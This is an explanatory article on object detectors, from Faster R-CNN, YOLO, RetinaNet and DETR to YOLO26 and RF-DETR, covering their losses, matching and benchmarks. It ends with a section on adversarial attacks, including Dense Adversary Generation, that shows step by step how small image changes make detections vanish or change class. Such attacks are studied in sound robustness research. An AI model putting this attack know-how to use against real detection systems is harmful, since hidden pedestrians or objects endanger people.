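The proposal network already scores boxes all over the image, so in principle it could also classify the objects and make the second stage unnecessary. Early tests were discouraging. Ren and colleagues trained a version of Fast R-CNN to classify about 20,000 regularly spaced boxes directly. It scored 53.8%, compared with 58.7% for two stages, and was slower because it had to pool features for so many boxes. Girshick had tried about 45,000 regularly spaced boxes and reached only 52.9%, but he noted that some undiscovered technique might make dense boxes work as well as proposals.

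YOLO (You Only Look Once), first released in 2015, predicts all boxes and classes in a single pass through the network, without pooling features for each box. It divides the image into a grid, and the cell that contains an object's centre predicts that object's box and class. The second version, YOLOv2, adopted anchors. According to *Surveying You Only Look Once (YOLO) Multispectral Object Detection Advancements* (2024), it scored 76.8% on VOC 2007 at 67 images per second.

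A single grid makes it hard to detect small objects. Faster R-CNN's feature map has one position for every 16 pixels in each direction, so an object 32 pixels wide spans only about two positions. Earlier layers have finer maps, but their filters respond to simpler patterns, such as edges. SSD (Single Shot MultiBox Detector, 2016) makes predictions from several layers, using the finer maps for small objects and the coarser ones for large objects. Its predictions for small objects therefore rely on simpler features than its predictions for large ones.

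A feature pyramid network adds those features to the finer maps. It enlarges the coarsest map to the size of the next finer one, merges the two, and repeats this down to the finest map in use. The resulting maps have different resolutions, but all contain information from the deepest layers. In *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) built their one-stage detector RetinaNet on such a pyramid, and found in early experiments that using only the last layer of the backbone gave low accuracy. Pyramids also helped two-stage detectors. A version of Faster R-CNN with a pyramid scored 18.2% on COCO's small objects, compared with 15.6% for one with the same 101-layer backbone but no pyramid.

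Redmon and Farhadi (2018), in *YOLOv3*, combined the grid with anchors and a similar pyramid. The detector makes predictions at three scales. For an image of 416 by 416 pixels, *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024) gives the grids as 13 × 13, 26 × 26 and 52 × 52, with three anchors per cell. The number of candidate boxes is therefore

3 × (13² + 26² + 52²) = 3 × (169 + 676 + 2,704) = 10,647.

About three quarters of the candidates come from the finest grid, where each cell covers only 8 by 8 pixels. With COCO's 80 classes, each candidate consists of four box values, one objectness score and 80 class scores, or 85 numbers. One pass of the network therefore outputs 904,995 numbers.

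YOLOv3 places each box with these formulas:

- horizontal position of the centre: c_x + σ(t_x)
- vertical position of the centre: c_y + σ(t_y)
- width of the box: p_w · e^(t_w)
- height of the box: p_h · e^(t_h)

The network outputs the four t values. The cell's top-left corner is at (c_x, c_y), measured in cells, and the anchor is p_w wide and p_h high. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into one between 0 and 1, so the centre of the box stays inside its cell. For a cell with c_x = 6 in the 13 × 13 grid, where cells are 32 pixels wide, a t_x of 0 gives σ(t_x) = 0.5, so the centre lies 6.5 cells, or 208 pixels, from the left edge of the image. If the anchor is 116 pixels wide and t_w is 0.2, the box is 116 × e^0.2 ≈ 142 pixels wide. When Redmon and Farhadi removed the S-shaped curve and predicted the centre directly, mAP fell by a couple of points.

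YOLOv3's anchors came from grouping the boxes in the COCO training data into nine clusters by size and shape. The smallest is 10 by 13 pixels and the largest is 373 by 326.

### The three-part loss

For each candidate, a detector like YOLOv3 has to learn whether there is an object, where its box lies and what class it belongs to. Its training loss has a term for each:

L = L_obj + L_box + L_cls

Training first matches each real object to the anchor that overlaps it best. Other anchors whose IoU with an object is above 0.5 count as neither right nor wrong, and the loss ignores their objectness. All remaining candidates count as background. If o is a candidate's objectness score, the objectness loss is

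L_obj = − Σ log(o) over matched candidates − Σ log(1 − o) over background candidates.

The localisation loss compares the predicted box values t with the correct values t̂, which come from running the box formulas backwards:

L_box = Σ [ (t̂_x − t_x)² + (t̂_y − t_y)² + (t̂_w − t_w)² + (t̂_h − t_h)² ] over matched candidates.

The classification loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. For class c, p_c is the predicted probability, and y_c is 1 if the object belongs to the class and 0 if it does not:

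L_cls = − Σ Σ [ y_c log(p_c) + (1 − y_c) log(1 − p_c) ] over matched candidates and all classes.

Because the questions are separate, one box can have two correct labels, such as "woman" and "person". Many implementations multiply each of the three terms by a weight.

Suppose a candidate matched to a dog has an objectness of 0.9, a "dog" probability of 0.8 and a probability of 0.001 for each of the other 79 classes. Its objectness loss is −log(0.9) = 0.11. Its classification loss is 0.30, with 0.22 from the "dog" class and 0.08 from the other classes. If its box values are off by 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, its localisation loss is the sum of their squares, 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.10. The candidate therefore adds 0.51 to the total loss. A background candidate with an objectness of 0.1 adds only its objectness loss of 0.11, because it has no correct box or class.

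Faster R-CNN has the same three kinds of loss, but splits them between its stages. The proposal network trains on objectness and box position. The second stage trains on class, with background as an additional class, and on box position again. Both stages replace the squared error of each box value with a function called smooth L1, where d is the error:

smooth L1(d) = 0.5 d² if |d| < 1, and |d| − 0.5 otherwise.

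An error of 4 gives a loss of 3.5 under this rule, compared with 8 if the loss were 0.5 d² for all errors. The slope never exceeds 1, so a few very bad boxes can't produce the huge updates that can make training unstable.

### Too much background

In an image with seven objects, YOLOv3 matches seven of its 10,647 candidates to objects, which leaves about 1,500 unmatched candidates for every matched one. Most of the unmatched candidates are easy to reject, like the patches of sky that hard negative mining removed from the part model's training, but there are so many that they can still dominate the loss.

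Two-stage detectors avoid much of this problem. The first stage discards most of the background, and developers choose the mix of examples used to train the second. Girshick, for example, drew a quarter of each Fast R-CNN batch from proposals that overlapped real objects. The proposal network has a similar imbalance, so Ren and colleagues trained it on 256 anchors per image, up to half of them positive. A one-stage detector has no later stage to correct the balance. SSD used hard negative mining. Lin and colleagues considered such sampling inefficient for dense detectors, so they changed the loss function so they could train on every candidate.

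They started from the usual loss for a yes-or-no question, cross-entropy. Let p be the predicted probability that a candidate contains an object of a given class, and let p_t be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. For a real object p_t = p, and for background p_t = 1 − p. The loss is then

CE(p_t) = −log(p_t).

If a model gives a background candidate a probability of p = 0.1 of being an object, it assigns p_t = 0.9 to the correct class, but the loss is still 0.105. Suppose there are 100,000 such candidates and 100 difficult ones, each with p_t = 0.1 and a loss of 2.30. The easy candidates add 10,536 to the total loss and the difficult ones add 230, so 98% of the loss comes from candidates the model already gets right.

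One common remedy is to multiply the loss of all background candidates by a small constant. This balances objects against background, but it reduces the loss of a difficult background candidate by the same factor as that of an easy one. Lin and colleagues wanted a factor that depends on difficulty instead, close to 1 when the model is badly wrong and close to 0 when it is confidently right. The quantity 1 − p_t has this property, and raising it to a power γ controls how sharply the factor falls. Multiplying it by the cross-entropy gives the focal loss:

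FL(p_t) = −(1 − p_t)^γ · log(p_t)

With γ = 0, the factor is always 1 and the formula is ordinary cross-entropy. Lin and colleagues got their best results with γ = 2. At p_t = 0.9, the factor is then (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, which reduces the loss from 0.105 to 0.00105. At p_t = 0.968, the loss is about a thousandth of the cross-entropy loss. A candidate with p_t of 0.5 or less keeps at least a quarter of its cross-entropy loss, because (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25.

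In the example above, the 100,000 easy candidates now contribute 105 instead of 10,536. The 100 difficult ones have a factor of 0.9² = 0.81 and contribute 187 instead of 230. Their share of the total rises from 2% to 64%.

The model's initial probabilities also need adjusting, because an untrained model normally gives every candidate a probability near 0.5 of being an object. With 100,000 background candidates, the total cross-entropy would start at about 69,000, almost all of it from background. Lin and colleagues set the initial probability to 0.01, which lowers this total to about 1,000. They found that this made training more stable with both cross-entropy and focal loss.

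### RetinaNet and YOLOv3

RetinaNet uses a feature pyramid with five levels and nine anchors at every position. This gives about 120,000 anchors for an image of 800 by 800 pixels, more than ten times as many as YOLOv3 has at 416 by 416. Two small networks process each level, one to classify the anchors and one to correct their boxes. RetinaNet has no separate objectness score, so it treats an anchor as background if all its class probabilities are low.

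These are the scores that the original papers reported on COCO's test images:

| Detector | AP | AP50 | AP75 | AP, small objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN with a feature pyramid | 36.2 | 59.1 | 39.0 | 18.2 |
| YOLOv2 | 21.6 | 44.0 | 19.2 | 5.0 |
| SSD513 | 31.2 | 50.4 | 33.3 | 10.2 |
| RetinaNet (101-layer backbone) | 39.1 | 59.1 | 42.3 | 21.8 |
| YOLOv3 (608 × 608 pixels) | 33.0 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 18.3 |

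In 2017, RetinaNet's 39.1% was higher than any published result from a single model, with one stage or two. Lin and colleagues credit the focal loss rather than the network's design. The comparison with Faster R-CNN is fairly well matched, because both detectors have a 101-layer backbone and a feature pyramid. However, RetinaNet has more anchor sizes and deeper output networks than Faster R-CNN's proposal stage, and Lin and colleagues report that the extra anchors helped. The loss may therefore not account for the entire 2.9-point gap.

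The focal loss did not help every one-stage detector. Redmon and Farhadi tried it in YOLOv3, and mAP fell by about 2 points. They suggested that YOLOv3 might already handle the imbalance because background candidates affect its objectness loss but not its class predictions, but they were not sure.

YOLOv3's main advantage was speed. It processed an image in 51 milliseconds, while a version of RetinaNet with nearly the same AP50 took 198 milliseconds on a similar graphics card. At 320 by 320 pixels, YOLOv3 took 22 milliseconds and still scored an AP of 28.2%. These times are from 2017 and 2018 and are a poor guide to how fast the same designs would run on current hardware.

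YOLOv3's boxes were also less precise. Its AP50 was only 1.2 points below that of the table's RetinaNet, but it was 7.9 points behind at the stricter IoU threshold of 0.75. Redmon and Farhadi questioned whether this mattered, citing a finding that people have difficulty telling an IoU of 0.3 from one of 0.5 by eye. Precision probably would matter for a robot arm that has to grip an object. Research on attacks usually uses a threshold of 0.5, where YOLOv3 does almost as well as the slower detectors.

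## What did transformers and text prompts change?

RetinaNet and YOLOv3 still relied on hand-designed anchors, a hand-written rule for matching anchors to real objects in training, and NMS. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, or "detection transformer", a detector that needs none of them. A transformer is a type of network built around an operation called attention and first developed for machine translation.

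### A fixed set of queries

DETR starts with an ordinary convolutional backbone, which shrinks the image by a factor of 32 in each direction. A 1,200 × 800 pixel image becomes a feature map of about 38 × 25 = 950 positions. The rest of the network turns this map into 100 predictions, whatever the image contains. Each prediction starts from an object query, a list of 256 numbers that the network learns during training and reuses for every image.

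Attention is how a query collects information from the map. The network compares query i with each position j to get a score s_ij, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

The query then receives the weighted average of the positions' features. With three positions and scores of 2, 0 and 0, the weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so most of the information comes from the first position.

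DETR uses attention in three places. In the encoder, every position on the map collects information from every other position. In each of the decoder's six layers, the queries collect information from each other and from the map. A small network then converts each query into a box and a class. One of the classes is "no object", which most of the 100 queries should return, since a COCO image has about seven objects on average.

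The model predicts box coordinates as fractions of the image's width and height, rather than as corrections to an anchor. Carion and colleagues plotted the boxes that 20 of the queries predicted across all of COCO's validation images, and found that each query specialized in certain image areas and box sizes. The queries therefore serve partly as anchors, but they are learned during training rather than set by hand.

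### Matching predictions to objects

Training has to decide which of the 100 predictions should have found which object. Faster R-CNN can match several anchors to the same dog, so it needs NMS to remove the extra boxes. DETR allows only one prediction per object. It computes a cost for every pairing of a prediction with a real object:

cost = −p + 5 · (total error in x, y, width and height) + 2 · (1 − GIoU)

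Here p is the predicted probability of the object's true class. Generalized IoU (GIoU) is IoU minus a penalty for empty space between the boxes, so it measures how far apart two boxes are even when they do not overlap.

Suppose an image contains two dogs side by side, with their centres at x = 0.40 and x = 0.50. Three predictions have centres at 0.44, 0.38 and 0.36, and "dog" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. All the boxes are 0.20 wide and have the same height and vertical position. Prediction 1 is off by 0.04 from the left dog and has an IoU of 0.16 / 0.24 = 0.67 with it, so the cost is −0.9 + 5 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.33 = −0.03. The other costs follow in the same way:

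| | Prediction 1 | Prediction 2 | Prediction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left dog | −0.03 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| Right dog | 0.32 | 1.70 | 2.05 |

Prediction 1 has the lowest matching cost for both dogs. Matching it to the left dog leaves the right dog with prediction 2, for a total of 1.67. Matching it to the right dog and prediction 2 to the left dog gives 0.39, the lowest of the six possible totals. Prediction 3 is left over, so training pushes it towards "no object", even though it is a reasonable box for the left dog.

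With 100 predictions and seven objects, there are about 80 trillion possible assignments. The Hungarian algorithm, a method from 1955, finds the one with the smallest total mismatch without trying them all. DETR then computes its loss from the matched pairs and adds a "no object" loss for the remaining predictions. It gives the "no object" loss a tenth of the weight because there are so many unmatched predictions.

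Because a second box on the same dog always counts as an error, the network learns not to produce one. It can do this because the queries exchange information in the decoder. Carion and colleagues tested this by running NMS on the output of each decoder layer. NMS improved the first layer's predictions, because the queries had not yet exchanged information and often produced duplicate boxes. In the last layers, it slightly lowered AP because it deleted some correct boxes.

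The fixed number of queries limits how many objects DETR can find. Carion and colleagues pasted copies of one object into a 10 × 10 grid and hid some of them. DETR found every copy when up to 50 were visible, but only about 30 when all 100 were. Such images are very unlike its training data, so the result is weak evidence about how DETR handles ordinary crowds.

### Why DETR trained slowly

DETR and a well-tuned Faster R-CNN with a feature pyramid both reached 42.0% AP on COCO, using about the same number of weights. DETR was much better on large objects but much worse on small ones. It also needed 500 epochs (passes through the training images), compared with 109 for Faster R-CNN.

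*Deformable DETR* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2020) traced both problems to attention. Before training, a query's scores for all positions are about the same, so each of the 950 positions gets a weight of about 0.001 and the query receives roughly an average of the whole image. The weights take a long time to concentrate on a few places during training, mostly the edges of objects. Detecting small objects requires a finer map, but the encoder compares every position with every other, so doubling the resolution gives four times as many positions and 16 times as many comparisons.

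In Deformable DETR, each query looks at only a few points. The network predicts where these points lie relative to a reference point, and how much weight each one gets:

output = Σ_k A_k · x(p + Δp_k)

Here p is the reference point, Δp_k the predicted offset to the k-th point, x the feature map and A_k that point's weight. Each of the eight parallel copies of the attention operation samples four points on each of four maps with different resolutions, 16 in total. For a 1,200 by 800 image, the four maps have about 20,000 positions. Each copy would need 400 million comparisons to compare all positions with each other, but only 320,000 samples to take 16 points for each position.

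| Detector (50-layer backbone) | Epochs | GPU hours | AP | AP, small | AP, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN with a feature pyramid | 109 | 380 | 42.0 | 26.6 | 53.4 |
| DETR | 500 | 2,000 | 42.0 | 20.5 | 61.1 |
| Deformable DETR | 50 | 325 | 43.8 | 26.4 | 58.0 |
| Deformable DETR, two-stage | 50 | 340 | 46.2 | 28.8 | 61.7 |

Zhu and colleagues also switched to focal loss and used 300 queries instead of 100. These changes explain little of the improvement. When they made the same changes to a higher-resolution version of DETR and trained it for 50 epochs, AP rose only from 35.3% to 36.2%.

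In the method in the table's last row, the first stage proposes boxes from the encoder's output, and the best of them become the decoder's queries. The older Faster R-CNN similarly passes region proposals to its second stage.

Researchers disagreed about why DETR was slow to train. *Teach-DETR* (2022) lists three explanations from the literature: queries take too long to focus on the right regions, the matching is unstable, or one-to-one matching is itself the problem. The example with two dogs shows how matching can be unstable. If prediction 2 got slightly worse and prediction 3 slightly better, they would swap roles, and training would start pushing prediction 2 towards "no object".

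The detector DINO (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) builds on an earlier remedy for this instability. During training, that remedy gives the decoder extra queries made by shifting and resizing the true boxes, and the decoder has to recover the originals. These queries need no matching because each distorted box comes from a known object. DINO adds a second set with larger distortions, for which the correct answer is "no object". This teaches the network to choose between two similar boxes near the same object. In one example from the paper, the earlier method put three boxes on a boy and DINO put one.

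DINO's queries also contain explicit boxes, which the encoder proposes for each image and the decoder adjusts layer by layer. In a sense, this brought anchors back, although nobody has to choose their shapes. With a 50-layer backbone, DINO reached 49.4% AP after only 12 epochs. With a much larger backbone and extra training on Objects365, a public dataset of 1.7 million labelled images, it scored 63.3% on COCO's test images, a record at the time and the first set by a transformer detector without NMS.

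Qiu, Li and Long (2026), in *Beyond Hungarian*, replaced the matching step with an attention layer that learns which queries belong to which objects. They report that this cut matching time by more than half.

### Real-time detectors without NMS

The early DETR models were too slow for video, but RT-DETR, a 2023 design, was fast enough. *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection* (2023) reports that it scored 53.1% AP at 108 images per second, and that it was faster and more accurate than YOLO detectors of similar size.

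The YOLO series then adopted one-to-one matching without switching to DETR's design. YOLO detectors normally train several candidates per object, which gives the network more examples to learn from but produces duplicates. *YOLOv10* (2024) describes a network with two heads on the same backbone, one trained on several candidates per object and the other on only the best. A simple ranking selects the best candidate, which worked as well as the Hungarian algorithm and took less training time. After training, the first head is removed and the second is used without NMS.

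YOLOv10 dropped NMS, but YOLO11 and YOLOv13 still used it. YOLO26, which the company Ultralytics built on YOLO11, has two heads like YOLOv10 and also works without NMS. The review *YOLO26* (2025) mistakenly calls it the first YOLO release to do so.

*Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) changed how the two heads are weighted during training. YOLOv10 weighted them equally throughout. In YOLO26, the head with several candidates per object starts with 80% of the weight and ends with 10%, so training gradually shifts to the head used after training. In a test on a smaller model, this raised AP without NMS from 46.4% to 46.7%.

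YOLO26 also fixed a problem with tiny objects. For a 640 by 640 pixel image, it makes one prediction at each position of three grids, or 80² + 40² + 20² = 8,400 candidates, with no anchors of different shapes. Earlier versions trained a candidate on an object only if the centre of the candidate's grid cell lay inside the object's box. An object less than 8 pixels wide could fall between the centres and add nothing to training. YOLO26 treats any side shorter than 8 pixels as 16 pixels long when it checks which centres lie inside the box. The score on small objects rose slightly, from 29.0% to 29.6%.

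Users of YOLO26 can keep either the head that needs NMS or the one that doesn't. Leaving out NMS lowers accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points across the five model sizes, from 57.5% to 56.9% for the largest, but it makes the detector easier to install on phones and other small devices. It also removes the step that some attacks target.

RF-DETR starts from DINOv2, a backbone pretrained on a very large collection of unlabeled images and unrelated to the DINO detector. In *RF-DETR*, Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) trained one network while randomly changing its image resolution and several other settings at every step. They then tested 6,468 combinations of settings and kept the best for each speed, without retraining. One of these settings is the number of decoder layers. With no decoder layers, RF-DETR becomes a one-stage detector much like YOLO, but without NMS.

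The scores are for COCO's validation images, and the times are for one image on an NVIDIA T4 graphics card. Jocher and colleagues measured YOLO26, and Robinson and colleagues measured the others.

| Detector | Uses NMS | AP | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11, extra large | yes | 50.9 | 10.5 |
| YOLO26, extra large | optional | 57.5 with, 56.9 without | 11.8 |
| D-FINE, extra large | no | 59.3 | 11.5 |
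| RF-DETR, extra large | no | 58.6 | 11.5 |
| RF-DETR, 2XL | no | 60.1 | 17.2 |
| RF-DETR, Max | no | 61.8 | 98.0 |

D-FINE is a successor to RT-DETR, as is *RT-DETRv4* (2025), which reports 57.0% for its largest version. Robinson and colleagues believe that RF-DETR 2XL, at about 58 images per second, was the first real-time detector to exceed 60%. Slower detectors had scored higher years earlier. DINO, for example, reached 63.2% on the same images in 2022.

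Jocher and colleagues say that YOLO26 has the best balance of speed and accuracy at its three larger sizes, which is hard to reconcile with the D-FINE and RF-DETR rows above. This may be partly because developers time and score their rivals differently. Robinson and colleagues found that published times for YOLO detectors often leave out NMS, and that heat can slow a graphics card enough to change the results. Many developers also measure speed with numbers rounded to 16 bits but accuracy with 32 bits. When Robinson and colleagues used the same rounded model for both, the medium YOLO11 scored 48.3% instead of the 51.5% its developers reported. D-FINE's score fell from 55.1% to 0.5% before they corrected how they exported it. A lead of one or two points between scores from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one detector is better.

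### Using words as classes

All of these detectors have a fixed list of classes. A COCO detector has 80 sets of learned weights, one per class, and adding "wheelbarrow" means collecting labelled images and training again. Open-vocabulary detectors replace those weights with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a text encoder computes from the class names. The detector produces a list of the same length for each candidate box, and the box's score for a class is higher the better its list matches that class's embedding.

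In YOLOE-26, the open-vocabulary version of YOLO26, the score of a candidate for a class name is

score = e^τ · (z · w) + b

where z is the candidate's list of numbers, w is the embedding of the name, and z · w is the sum of the products of their entries. The scale τ and the offset b are learned, and an S-shaped function then turns the score into a probability. Suppose z is (2, 1, 0), "dog" is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "bus" is (0, 0.6, 0.8), with a scale e^τ of 5 and an offset of −8. The products are 2.2 for "dog" and 0.6 for "bus", which give scores of 3 and −5 and probabilities of 0.95 and 0.007. To look for wheelbarrows as well, the user only has to add the embedding of that word.

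The offset starts at −10, so before training every candidate has a probability of about 0.00005 for every name. This has the same purpose as RetinaNet's low initial probability.

Text-prompted detectors differ in how early they combine text and image, and Jocher and colleagues summarize the main designs. GLIP treats detection as matching phrases in a sentence to regions of the image. Training raises each region's score with the words that describe it and lowers its score with the others. Grounding DINO applies this idea to a transformer detector and mixes text and image features inside the network, so the words can influence which features it extracts. YOLO-World adds text to a YOLO network that is fast enough for real-time use, with text embeddings from CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions.

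The largest YOLOE-26 scores 40.6% AP with text prompts on LVIS, a benchmark with over 1,000 categories, many of them rare. Better training labels account for part of this score. People had left many objects in the training images unlabelled, so Jocher and colleagues ran an earlier detector with a list of 4,585 class names and added its high-confidence boxes to the labels. This raised a smaller model's AP by 1.3 points.

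Some objects are hard to describe in words, such as a new type of defect in a factory part. YOLOE-26 can also take an example image instead of text, and its largest version scores 38.5% with image prompts.

SAM 3, a model that outlines objects pixel by pixel, also accepts both kinds of prompt. Its predecessor, SAM 2, needed a click or a box to show where an object was. SAM 3 can take a phrase such as "segment all ripe apples" and search the whole image. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) attributes this ability to a common set of features that the model learns for text and images. SAM 3 separates recognizing a concept from locating it. The smallest rectangle around each outline gives a bounding box. *SAM 3* (2025) reports twice the performance of earlier systems on a benchmark introduced with the model, but also that it struggles with terms from outside its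 training domains.

Grounding DINO has a similar limit. It needs further training on unusual categories, and Robinson and colleagues found that this training may erase the benefit of understanding words. They trained the model on 100 specialized datasets, once with real class names and once with numbers in their place. Average AP was 62.3% with names and 62.5% with numbers.

Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, can write the boxes themselves. If a user asks for the dogs in a photograph, the model generates a name and four coordinates for each dog, piece by piece, like any other text. It needs no anchors, queries or NMS, and the request can be as specific as "the dog behind the fence". However, the model must generate at least 35 pieces of text in sequence for seven objects, whereas DETR produces all of its boxes at once. Carion and colleagues chose DETR's parallel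 design partly because generating outputs one at a time is slow. A plain list of boxes also has no confidence scores, so an evaluator has to get a ranking from another source before computing AP.

### What COCO no longer measures well

AP on COCO has risen from 21.9% for the original Faster R-CNN to about 60% for real-time detectors, but recent gains on COCO do not always carry over to other images. Robinson and colleagues trained and tested detectors on RF100-VL, the collection of 100 specialized datasets they used for Grounding DINO. Moving from the smallest YOLOv8 to the medium one adds 12.1 points on COCO, from 35.2% to 47.3%, but only 1.5 points on RF100-VL. The same step for RF-DETR adds 6.7 points on COCO and 3.9 on RF100-VL.

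D-FINE's advantage over RT-DETR also shrinks. Its medium version leads by 6 points on COCO (55.0% to 49.0%) but by only 1 point on RF100-VL. At the lenient IoU threshold of 0.5, it is slightly behind on RF100-VL. Robinson and colleagues suggest that D-FINE's developers had tuned its training settings too closely to COCO.

This evidence is somewhat weakened because several of RF-DETR's developers also created RF100-VL. On RF100-VL, YOLOv8's medium version scores only 6.4% on small objects, compared with 35.8% for RF-DETR, and such a large gap may partly reflect how the developers ran the test. The comparison between D-FINE and RT-DETR does not have this problem, since they developed neither detector.

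One likely cause of the mismatch is that developers use the same 5,000 validation images to choose a model and to report its score. If they try enough settings, some will do well on those images by luck. In Jocher and colleagues' step-by-step account of a small YOLO26, a search over training settings raised the score with NMS by 0.6 points, more than any single change to the network. Luck may also have inflated RF-DETR's scores, because Robinson and colleagues chose its settings from thousands of combinations based on validation scores. They recommend that developers also report results on datasets with separate, public test images.

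Extra training data also makes COCO scores harder to compare. RF-DETR, YOLO26 and the record version of DINO were all trained on Objects365 before COCO, so part of their lead over older detectors comes from more data. When Robinson and colleagues swapped the DINOv2 backbone into an older detector, AP rose by 2 points, and longer training on Objects365 added another 0.7 points.

The single average also hides large differences in accuracy between object sizes. RF-DETR 2XL scores 76.2% on large objects but only 43.2% on those smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. A distant pedestrian can easily be that small in an image from a car's camera.

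## How does an invisible change to an image make objects vanish or change class?

All the detectors described so far score many candidates before they report a few boxes. Faster R-CNN passes 300 proposals to its classifier, YOLOv3 scores 10,647 candidates and DETR has 100 queries. To make one pedestrian disappear, an attacker has to find a single change to the image that lowers the score of every candidate that fits the pedestrian.

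Suppose a detector with a confidence threshold of 0.5 has three overlapping candidate boxes for one person, A, B and C, with confidences of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.69. On the clean image, NMS keeps A and deletes B and C as duplicates. If an attacker lowers only A's confidence below the threshold, the detector still reports the person, because B now has the highest score and NMS keeps it.

Lowering one candidate can even raise another, because they share pixels. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a raw score of 0 before the S-shaped function, so all three raw scores have to fall below 0. Let u and v be changes to two groups of pixels, each between −8 and 8, and suppose the raw scores respond like this:

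- A: 2.9 − 0.5u + 0.1v
- B: 1.7 − 0.4u − 0.1v
- C: 0.8 + 0.1u − 0.3v

The best attack on A alone is u = 8 and v = −8, but this raises C's raw score from 0.8 to 4.0. To attack all three, the attacker adds up their slopes, which gives −0.8 for u and −0.3 for v. Raising both u and v therefore lowers the sum of their scores.

| Change to the image | A | B | C | Detector reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
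| None | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.69 | A |
| u = 8, v = −8 (attack on A alone) | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.98 | C |
| u = 8, v = 8 (attack on all three) | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.31 | nothing |

The joint attack lowers A less than the attack on A alone does, but it hides the person. In a real network the slopes change as the image changes, so the attacker has to recompute them after every step.

Overlapping objects seem to make detections harder to remove. In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024) attacked the detector YOLOv8 by changing only pixels inside its predicted boxes. They needed 90 steps to remove all detections from an image with separate boxes, but about 580 for one in which an orange's box lay inside a person's. These are only two images, and they differ in more than the overlap.

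### Dense Adversary Generation

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), an attack on Faster R-CNN. DAG treats each proposal as a separate classification problem and tries to make the detector misclassify them all at once.

DAG targets the proposals on the clean image that overlap a real object with an IoU above 0.1 and have a confidence above 0.1 for that object's class. It gives each target a wrong label by randomly shuffling the list of classes once per image, so in one image all dogs might be labeled as chairs and all cars labeled as birds. The list includes background, so each shuffle gives one class "background" as its wrong label.

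The loss adds up the lead of the correct label over the wrong one:

L = Σ_n [ f_correct(X + r, t_n) − f_wrong(X + r, t_n) ]

Here X is the image, r is the change to it, t_n is the n-th target, and f is a raw class score. A proposal with a raw score of 6 for "dog" and 1 for "chair" adds 5 to the loss. If the attack changes these scores to 3 and 4, the proposal adds −1.

The attack lowers this loss as follows:

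1. Find the targets that the detector still classifies correctly. Xie and colleagues call these the active target set.
2. For each active target, compute the gradient of the wrong label's score minus the gradient of the correct label's score, and add up the results to get r_m.
3. Rescale the sum so that its largest entry is 0.5: r′_m = (0.5 / ‖r_m‖∞) · r_m.
4. Add r′_m to the image and go back to the first step.
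5. Stop when no active targets are left, or after 150 rounds.

The first step drops proposals that the detector already gets wrong, so the attack doesn't waste effort on them. It rechecks every proposal in each round and adds back any that have regained their correct label. A proposal is dropped as soon as any wrong class has the highest score, so a dog that was supposed to become a chair may end up labeled as a horse.

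The rescaling in the third step preserves the relative sizes of the changes. If three entries of r_m are 0.02, −0.01 and 0.004, the image changes by 0.5, −0.25 and 0.1 at those points. The gradient-sign method would change all three by the same amount, including the one that matters least.

DAG has no perturbation budget, so 150 rounds of 0.5 could in principle change a pixel value by 75 on the scale from 0 to 255. But the attack needed an average of 41 rounds on one version of Faster R-CNN, and fewer than 1% of images still had active targets at the end. When Chow and colleagues ran DAG on their own Faster R-CNN, the largest change to any pixel value was about 6.

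### Proposals that move

DAG computes its changes for a fixed list of proposals, but the proposal network produces somewhat different boxes when it runs on the changed image. The second stage may classify these new boxes correctly even though it would misclassify all the original ones.

Xie and colleagues dealt with this by attacking many more proposals. The proposal network normally uses NMS to delete any box whose IoU with a higher-scoring one exceeds 0.70. They raised this limit to 0.90 when they collected the targets, which increased the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000. If equal-sized boxes are 100 pixels wide and differ only by a sideways shift, NMS deletes neighbours up to 17 pixels away under the old limit, but only up to 5 pixels away under the new one.

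Because the targets are so dense, a new proposal on the changed image usually lies within a few pixels of one the attack has already dealt with. The two boxes contain almost the same part of the image, so the detector is likely to get both wrong. This heuristic is not guaranteed to work, but Xie and colleagues found that the attack became stronger as they raised the limit.

### The shuffled pattern

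Xie and colleagues tested DAG on the 4,952 test images of VOC 2007, using four versions of Faster R-CNN, two with a VGG16 backbone and two with the shallower ZFNet. As a control, they also shuffled the rows and columns of each finished pattern before adding it to the image. The scores are mAP in percent.

| Backbone and training images | Clean | DAG | DAG, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet, VOC 2007 | 58.70 | 3.61 | 58.33 |
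| ZFNet, VOC 2007 and 2012 | 61.07 | 1.95 | 60.94 |
| VGG16, VOC 2007 | 69.14 | 5.92 | 68.68 |
| VGG16, VOC 2007 and 2012 | 72.07 | 3.36 | 71.97 |

The shuffled pattern contains the same values as the original, so its largest and average changes are the same. It lowers the last detector's mAP by only 0.10 points, whereas the original lowers it by 68.71. The detector therefore fails because of how the changes are arranged, not because of the amount of noise.

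In the earlier example of 270,000 pixel values, changing each value by 8 in the harmful direction raised the loss by 2.16, or 0.000008 per value. If the directions are random instead, about half of the changes raise the loss and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The typical net effect is √270,000 × 0.000008, or about 0.004.

However, shuffling destroys both the shape of the pattern and its alignment with the objects in the image, so the control does not show whether the shape, the alignment, or both matter.

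In both pairs of detectors, the one trained on more images had a lower mAP under attack. Xie and colleagues concluded that detectors trained on more data are often more sensitive, but two pairs are weak evidence for a general rule.

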